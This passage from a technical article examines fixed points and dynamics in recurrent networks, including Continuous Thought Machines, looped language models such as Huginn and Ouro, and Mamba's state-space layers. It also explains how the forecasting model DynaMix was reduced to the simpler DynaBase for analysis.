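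The fixed point moves at every tick, and the network's state follows one tick behind. The state's average distance was 5.9 from the previous fixed point and 41.4 from the current one, a ratio of 7. Strong attraction is enough to explain this lag. Suppose the fixed point moves one unit per tick in a straight line, and each step reduces the state's distance from it to 15 per cent of its previous value. The distance d from the previous fixed point then settles where d = 0.15(d + 1), which gives about 0.18. The distance from the current one is 1.18, or 6.7 times as far.

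The fixed points contain information about the image from the first tick, when a linear classifier could use them to tell 50 classes apart with 82 per cent accuracy. In the flip-flop network, the resting state was the answer, but this model's answer depends on the whole path rather than on any single state or fixed point. When Hannagan froze the neurons after tick 4 and let the memory continue to accumulate their activity, accuracy at the last tick fell from 73 to 28 per cent, even though the model became more certain.

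The study also found that a hidden chain does not cause the waves of activity that travel across the neurons during the 50 ticks. The structure of the Jacobian suggested that it passes activity along such a chain. If the chain caused the waves, neurons further along it should peak later, but the correlation between position in the chain and time of peak activity was −0.08.

### What the architecture supplies

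The fixed points of a Continuous Thought Machine were attracting even before training. The largest eigenvalue at these points had a median magnitude of 0.05 in a completely untrained network, 0.24 in one with trained image features and an untrained core, and 0.15 in the trained network. Only the trained network can classify images, so the existence of attracting fixed points does not explain how it does so.

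A property that comes from the architecture can still be useful in an audit, because it may hold for every set of weights. But finding out what a network learned requires comparing it with an untrained copy. Hannagan found that training raised the ratio of the operator norm to the largest eigenvalue from about 7 to about 23, and that the untrained maps did not amplify disturbances. Smaller versions reached 95 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits and 84 per cent on small photographs with little or no amplification, so not every classification task requires this mechanism.

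In many looped language models, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly, the architecture can guarantee a fixed point. These models add the original input again at every pass, which is called input injection. If S is the block, u the input and x the state, the update is x(k+1) = S(u + x(k)). Pethick rewrites it with z = (u + x)/2 and T(z) = S(2z), which gives

z(k+1) = ½ u + ½ T(z(k)).

The factor of ½ halves every difference between two states, so the whole update brings states closer together as long as T multiplies distances by at most some fixed factor below 2. Each input then has exactly one fixed point, whatever the block has learned. Mathematicians have known this scheme as Halpern iteration since 1967.

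In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested untrained 12-layer models. Most of the arrangements they tried converged with input injection, but none was stable without it. Convergence in a trained model with input injection is therefore weak evidence about what the model has learned.

A random matrix with n rows has, on average, only about √(2n/π) real eigenvalues. For n = 4,096, the width of Llama 3.1 8B, that is about 51, so nearly 99 per cent of the eigenvalues are complex. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) reports a similar share in trained transformers, where about 98 per cent of the eigenvalues of the averaged Jacobians are complex in every layer of every model it examines. It concludes from this that trained transformers route information through rotations. The paper's comparison with untrained weights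 is more informative than the share of complex eigenvalues, and shows that training makes the amount of non-normality change systematically from layer to layer.

### Fixed points in looped language models

Looped language models suit fixed-point analysis better than ordinary ones because they apply the same block many times before predicting the next token, while the input text stays constant. The state has one vector for each token in the text.

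*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), which introduced the 3.5-billion-parameter model Huginn, reported that the states of many tokens converge, while others trace orbits or drift steadily in one direction. Blayney and colleagues then ran four models for 128 passes on 256 school mathematics problems:

| Model | Usual passes in training | Input injection | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
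| Huginn | 32 | yes | converges |
| Retrofitted Llama | 32 | yes | converges |
| Parcae | 8 | yes | converges |
| Ouro | 4 | no | keeps drifting |

In the models that converge, each layer of the block settles at its own fixed point. If a complete pass through a block of four layers returns the state it started with, the state after each layer must also be the same on every pass. The state therefore follows a closed loop from layer to layer.

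Orbits and drifts were rare. They occurred for about 0.02 per cent of tokens in Huginn, and for 0.14 per cent when a long description of the assistant's character came before the problem. Because each text contains many tokens, the shares of problems with at least one such token were higher, at 0.8 and 2.8 per cent respectively. The exact figures depend on thresholds that Blayney and colleagues chose by inspecting plots.

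Other looped models may not settle. *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (2025) trained one with 96 million parameters and measured a Lyapunov exponent of 0.196, which suggests mild chaos. At that rate, a small difference between two states would grow more than 500-fold in 32 passes.

All these results come from running the models on particular texts, and each text has its own fixed points. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 texts of 100 tokens, so a complete catalogue of fixed points would be impossible even if a computer could find all those for one text instantly.

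### What these fixed points explain

Fixed points help explain why some looped models, such as Huginn, keep working when run for more passes than in training, while others, such as Ouro, do not. Because these two models differ in many ways, Blayney and colleagues trained versions of a small Parcae model in which a number ρ set how much of the state carried over directly from one pass to the next. Training used at most 16 passes. When the models ran for more, predictions stayed equally good with ρ = 0.25, but with ρ = 1 the state kept growing and predictions got worse.

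The number ρ describes only the linear part of the update, and networks with the same linear part can behave very differently. Kim (2026), in *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers*, trained tiny looped transformers to decide whether a number was positive or negative and to remember the decision. The linear part had a largest eigenvalue of 0.90 in all of them. Ten networks that differed only in their initial weights all reached 100 per cent accuracy. Kim then increased the evidence against a stored decision and followed its fixed point:

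- in five networks, it collided with a saddle and disappeared;
- in one, it became unstable, and the state kept moving within bounds;
- in one, both decisions remained stable over the whole range tested;
- three networks had only one stable state to begin with.

The collisions allow an unusually precise prediction. Just beyond one, the update along the slowest direction is approximately

u(t+1) = u(t) + gε + b u(t)²,

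where ε is how far the evidence exceeds the collision value, and g and b are constants that one can compute from the trained weights. This is the slow point from the section on numerical search. The state needs about (π/2)/√(gbε) passes to leave it, so a problem four times closer to the collision takes twice as long. In seven networks, the measured times agreed with this formula to within a few per cent.

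Kim also showed that if the values of ε in a set of problems are evenly spread, the share of problems that need more than N passes falls as 1/N², so ten times as many passes leave a hundredth as many problems unfinished. The simulations confirmed this too. However, these networks read a single token and have states of 16 to 20 numbers, and nobody has yet shown that the formula describes a large language model.

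Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, tested a mechanism by intervening on two larger networks that solve puzzles. Near a solution, the state often oscillates around the fixed point. They computed the Jacobian at that point, identified the oscillation that decays most slowly, removed it from the state once, and let the network continue. The network settled about as many steps sooner as they had predicted from the Jacobian, and its answer did not change. They chose cases in which one slow oscillation dominated, so the result may not hold for every puzzle.

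They also found that one of the networks became less accurate when they began suppressing the oscillation before the answer had stabilised. The oscillation can therefore be useful while the network is computing its answer and only cause delay afterwards. The eigenvalues at the fixed point do not show when the oscillation stops being useful.

Convergence also explains when a looped model can save memory. A language model stores information about every earlier token, and a looped model would normally store it separately for every pass. If the states have converged, storing only the last pass should be enough. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that this works well for models trained with varying numbers of passes. In a 1.6-billion-parameter model always trained with the same number of passes, it cut accuracy on mathematics problems from 50.6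 to 21.2 per cent. They also found that the number of passes needed for convergence varies between tokens and depends little on their position in the text.

None of this explains how a model reaches its answer. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) decoded Huginn's intermediate states and found little evidence that it reasons step by step in them. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports that interventions on Ouro, but not on Huginn, have to cover every remaining pass. This suggests the two models maintain information in different ways.

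The same answer can also come from different computations. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) trained two small models, one with eight passes and the other with six, to find the node eight steps from a starting node in a graph. Both could reach the right node, but the model with six passes had to advance at an irregular speed. A model that uses the same weights on every pass can therefore perform different operations on different passes, and its final state does not show which computation produced it.

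### Language models built from state-space layers

Mamba is a family of language models that read text one token at a time through state-space layers. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) explains that the layers' matrices depend on the current token, so there is no single map whose fixed points describe the model.

If the same token repeats forever, the first layer's matrices stop changing and its state approaches a single fixed point, as in any stable linear state-space layer. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 50,000 fixed points, and alternating pairs of tokens could produce more than a billion 2-cycles. These can all be calculated from the weights, but ordinary text doesn't repeat long enough for them to matter.

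It is more useful to calculate how much of one token remains after the next few. In Mamba, the matrix that carries the state forward is diagonal, so each component of the state is multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the token being read. Ten tokens with a factor of 0.99 leave about 90 per cent of the earlier information, and one more with a factor of 0.1 reduces this to 9 per cent. The growth seen with the two alternating matrices cannot occur here, because a product of such factors never exceeds 1. This analysis covers only the recurrence inside one layer. The factors in higher layers depend on the output of the lower layers, so they can change whenever the earlier text does.

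*First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) studies how tokens move from layer to layer, instead of how the state moves from token to token. It treats each token as a point moving on a sphere and examines when all the points end up in the same place. Only the token itself and earlier tokens influence each point, so the first token, which has none before it, has the simplest motion. The analysis concerns the limit of infinite depth, so it describes a real model, which has a finite number of layers, only if the points have come close to that limit by the last layer.

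### From DynaMix to DynaBase

If a model is too complicated to analyse, another option is to simplify it until analysis becomes possible. Hemmer and colleagues reduced the pretrained forecasting model DynaMix to DynaBase for this purpose.

DynaMix contains several AL-RNNs, called experts. At each step, an attention mechanism compares the current state with every point in the context, and a gating network uses the result to set how much each expert contributes to the next state. The experts are piecewise-linear, but their contributions vary smoothly with the state, so the complete model has no exact linear regions. DynaMix was trained on about 600,000 trajectories of 34 systems and can continue a time series from a system outside its training data.

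The simplification went as follows:

1. Make the gating network linear.
2. Remove the ReLUs from the experts and merge the experts into one linear map.
3. Reduce the state to the measured variables.
4. Replace the attention mechanism's weighted average with the single nearest context point c, and remove the random noise that DynaMix adds to the comparison.
5. Write the next state as Az + B₁c + B₂c′ + h, where c′ is the point that followed c in the context.
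6. Require that rotating, reflecting or shifting the coordinates makes no difference to the forecast.

The first three steps cost nothing on the 54 test systems. The table shows median errors, so lower is better:

| Model | Attractor shape | Frequency spectrum | Next 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original DynaMix | 3.80 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Linear experts and gating | 3.10 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| The same, with measured variables only | 2.85 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

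Hemmer and colleagues did not score the fourth step separately. They justify it by the attention mechanism's temperature, which determines how much more weight nearby points get than distant ones. DynaMix had learned a temperature of about 0.06, and they conclude that it was already selecting essentially one point. But at this temperature, a context point 0.06 further away than the nearest one still gets 37 per cent of the nearest point's weight, so DynaMix may be averaging over several neighbours when the context is densely sampled.

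The sixth step removes almost all the remaining parameters. With two or more variables, a matrix that commutes with every rotation and reflection can only scale its input, and the constant h must be zero. This leaves αz + βc + γc′. Shifting z, c and c′ by a vector v changes the forecast by (α + β + γ)v. This change must equal v, so the three coefficients sum to 1 and only two are free.

If the state coincides with a context point, the forecast should be the point that followed it. This requires β = −α, which removes another parameter and gives the one-parameter version from the first section, z(t+1) = c′ + α(z(t) − c).

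### Copying and chaos

When α = 0, DynaBase always jumps to the successor of the nearest context point. Hemmer and colleagues prove that this is the same as context parroting, an existing forecasting method, if each context point is a short window of consecutive values. Context parroting finds the stretch of the context that most resembles the latest values and copies what came next. Since the context contains only finitely many points, the forecast always ends in a cycle, even if the data came from a chaotic system.

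Values of α above 1 can produce chaos. Their example has the context −1, 1, −1 and α = 2, which gives

z(t+1) = 2z(t) + 3 if z(t) ≤ 0

z(t+1) = 2z(t) − 3 if z(t) > 0.

A state between −3 and 3 stays in that range, but each step doubles small differences between trajectories on the same side of zero. The Lyapunov exponent is ln 2, the same as for the tent map.

DynaBase's fixed points are easy to find. The states nearest to a given context point c form a region, and setting the next state equal to the present one gives the candidate

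z* = c + (c − c′)/(α − 1).

With α = 1.01, the candidate lies 100 times as far from c as c′ does, in the opposite direction. The candidate is virtual unless c is still the nearest context point to it, so real fixed points are likely only where the recorded system was barely moving. A context of 2,000 points gives just 1,999 candidates to check.

The value of α depends on the training goal. When Hemmer and colleagues minimised the error one step ahead, α was usually below 1, which rules out chaos. When they fitted the shape of the whole attractor, the median α was about 1.01, and the models' Lyapunov exponents correlated with those of the real systems at about 0.90, compared with 0.18 for one-step training. A forecasting model whose design allows chaos may therefore fail to reproduce it because of its training goal.

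They also estimated a single value, 1.006, from separate training systems and used it for all 54 test systems without further fitting. The median error over the next ten steps was 0.13, less than half that of DynaMix.

### Does the simpler model explain the original?

The reduction shows that a model can score well on these 54 systems without ReLUs, several experts or a complicated gating network, but DynaMix may still use them. DynaBase has far fewer parameters and a smaller state, so it cannot be the same computation with only the unimportant parts removed. Two models with similar average scores can also fail on different systems.

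DynaMix and DynaBase are known to behave differently in at least one way. Hemmer and colleagues report that DynaMix can forecast from starting points away from the context. In their test system, DynaBase failed to do this, jumping straight to the context with α = 0 and failing to approach the cycle with α = 1. It did better after they refitted α on an extra piece of trajectory that started away from the cycle. DynaBase is therefore a good hypothesis about how DynaMix continues a familiar trajectory, but an incomplete one about how DynaMix handles new starting points.

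A further test of the hypothesis would be to give both models the same contexts, especially unusual ones, and compare their forecasts step by step. Another would be to move the nearest context point slightly in DynaMix and check whether the forecast changes as DynaBase predicts. Agreement in these tests would be better evidence of a shared mechanism than equal scores.

Even then, a proof about DynaBase would not automatically apply to DynaMix. For instance, the theorem that trajectories cannot diverge when α is between 0 and 1 depends on DynaBase's exact formula. An auditor who needs that guarantee has to deploy DynaBase itself, as with the networks that Tamura and Tanaka simplified and retrained. Deploying DynaBase may even improve accuracy for short forecasts of low-dimensional systems. But nobody has found a replacement for language models that is both this simple and equally capable.
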